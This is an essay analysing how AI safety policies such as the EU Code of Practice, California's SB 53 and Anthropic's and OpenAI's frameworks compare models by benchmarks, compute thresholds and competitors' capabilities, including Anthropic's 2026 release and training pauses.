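The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer does not need independent evaluators for the risk in question. The reference model must generally have gone through the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risk.

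The benchmark condition is a form of dominance. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. A company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If the condition holds exactly, the company can't make its new model pass by choosing convenient weights.

If all four tests in the table are relevant and A is the reference, A's assessment can also cover C, but not B or D. The Code is more flexible than this because it applies the comparison to one risk at a time. The next table assumes that the biology and cybersecurity tests are each relevant only to their own risk.

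| New model | Biology (A scores 40) | Cybersecurity (A scores 50) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 75, fresh assessment | 41, may inherit |
| C | 35, may inherit | 45, may inherit |
| D | 50, fresh assessment | 85, fresh assessment |

This seems sensible, because B's skill in biology is no reason to repeat a cybersecurity assessment. If B had passed a biology assessment, D could inherit that too, since D's 50 in biology is below B's 75.

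Low benchmark scores don't prove that a model is safe. C might be much better than A at something that nobody tested, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test for this called a threat simulation. Novices might carry out a harmless version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators would compare how often they succeed. A company that relies on quick benchmarks to avoid further testing would not run this experiment.

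Capability scores also don't measure safeguards. A copy of A that never refuses a request could have the same scores and be far more dangerous. The Code therefore also requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no change in the model or its safeguards that would raise the risk. These conditions are useful, but they can't protect against a difference the developer hasn't noticed.

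Noise can make the rule reject a harmless update or miss a real improvement. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference, and chance errors on five tests are independent. If we ignore ties, the new model has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on any of the five, so without a margin the rule would reject about 97% of such harmless updates. But if a model is truly 5 percentage points better on a test of 100 questions, with scores near 50%, it still has about a 24% chance of scoring no higher. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 1%.

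The Code asks companies to leave a safety margin for such uncertainty but does not give a figure. When the danger is serious, the company should have to show that the new model is unlikely to be more capable than its predecessor. Otherwise the company could pass more easily by using very small tests.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need. Regulators can therefore apply a compute threshold early, without choosing benchmarks or deciding how much biology matters compared with coding. The drawback is that computing power does not predict capability accurately.

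Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that a model can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations of training. On December 4, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that these figures include training after pretraining.

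Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not frontier models under SB 53, even if they are among the best in the world. Developers would therefore not have to publish the transparency report that the law requires with each new frontier model. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer because of its larger models. A reply to backslashN notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more.

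Better methods keep lowering the computing power needed for a given ability. According to a guess in the same reply, Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods could reach its level with a third as many. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, matching Fable 5 would take 10^26 operations after one year, which is California's threshold, and 10^25 after about three years, which is the EU's.

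Meanwhile, as computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful, more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If typical training runs grew at that rate, they would go from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold itself in about two and a half years. By then, a model just over the threshold might be far behind the leaders. The same rule can therefore exclude an efficient leading model and include one that few would call frontier.

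Legislators could set the threshold for frontier models relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its computing power. That would stop the number of covered models from growing simply because developers use more computing power. But it would still miss a specialized model trained efficiently with less computing power, and a single enormous run would immediately exempt many other models. SB 53 instead has a state agency review its definitions every year and recommend changes.

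Compute thresholds also matter for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. According to another reply, secret projects would be easier than some planners assumed, so a pause could not last as long. If the most dangerous abilities need so much computing power that they appear only in the largest models, monitoring could still work for a time.

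The EU's combination of compute and capabilities seems better than compute alone. Most large models fall under the rule automatically, and the Commission can add a smaller one if its capabilities are equivalent. Somebody still has to notice that smaller model, so developers would also need to report test results for models below the compute threshold.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Some commitments depend on how a company compares with its competitors. Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

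| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
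| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment will rarely apply if the companies stay close together. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A competitor three months behind will presumably have a comparable model "soon", although the policy does not define that word either.

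In November, Anthropic reported that it had met the research threshold as a company but that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model.

The second commitment compares overall reductions in risk, so it has the same problem as an overall capability score. If one company is better at blocking requests about weapons and another is better at protecting its models from theft, their safeguards form crossing profiles, and Anthropic would have to decide how much of one protection makes up for a lack of the other. The third commitment avoids this problem by considering one safeguard at a time, but it is the weakest because it never requires a delay.

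OpenAI's 2025 framework compared models separately for each danger. If a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards for that danger. It first had to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This is safer than comparing general capability, because a rival's dangerous hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

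The same point applies when a company argues that its model adds little to a risk that others have already created. If A is already available, releasing D may add little risk in coding but a great deal in cybersecurity, so comparing overall scores would not be enough to support the argument. Anthropic's policy requires extra analysis, including a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', if the company relies on such an argument while the risk from the whole industry is high. If the argument plays a major role in the company's decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

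In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company behind the leaders can still influence them, he argues, but less strongly. Whether Anthropic is ahead, however, may depend on whether models are compared on coding, mathematics or cybersecurity.

### What did Anthropic pause?

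Some early reports treated several different decisions as one. For example, Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Lotz and Nolan (2026) say the six weeks applied to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, although Nolan's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to the release. As quoted and summarised in these articles, Amodei described separate measures.

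| Measure | Models covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | "New frontier models" | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | During further testing and work on monitoring |
| Delay in pretraining | The next model | At least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January |
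| Wait before using a model to improve future ones | Each model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days, as an experiment |

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes the pause as covering new advanced models in general, not one model. The pause does not withdraw existing models, and the word "general" may allow Anthropic to give selected users early access.

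The announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic could release a new model that is cheaper and weaker overall than Fable 5.2 but better at finding software flaws. If models are compared by overall capability, it isn't a frontier model, so Anthropic could release it. But Anthropic paused releases because its classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require, and that reason applies to any model with new dangerous skills. By the same reasoning, a model that improves only at writing poetry would not need to wait. The reason for the pause therefore supports comparing models on each dangerous ability, though Anthropic has not said that it does so.

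The 14-day wait is also ambiguous, because "advances the frontier" could refer to Anthropic's own best model or to the best model from any company. The wait is meant as a first step towards a limit on AI systems that improve themselves without human guidance, so a model's ability to do AI research matters most. A company that ranked models by overall ability could avoid the wait by training a model that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else.

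Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait before companies can use a "significantly more powerful" model to develop the next one. Nolan reports that he suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Legislators would have to define "significantly more powerful" much more carefully than a company does in a voluntary experiment. They could name the relevant tests of AI research and require a wait after a large enough gain on any of them.

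### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't reliably stop others from removing its safeguards. Policymakers therefore want to know how soon such models will match the best closed ones. The usual measure is the time since the leading closed models reached the best open-weight model's current score.

Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the test. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's general scores and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two figures cover different models and dates, so cybersecurity may not explain all of the difference.

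If both are roughly right, a government that used the general figure would underestimate how long it has to prepare for a new hacking ability in open-weight models. It might expect three months to repair important software when it has six or seven. For another ability, it could overestimate the time. Kimi was the best of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, so open-weight models were not behind on that test.

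Such comparisons also matter for security under the EU's Code of Practice, which exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. Suppose A is open-weight and D is not. If "inferior" means worse overall, D's lower mean would exempt its developer from having to protect it against theft. But A scores 50 on cybersecurity and D scores 85, so downloading A would not give anyone D's cybersecurity skills. The exemption makes sense only if the free model is at least as good on every dangerous ability. By that standard, C in the table would be exempt, but B and D would not.
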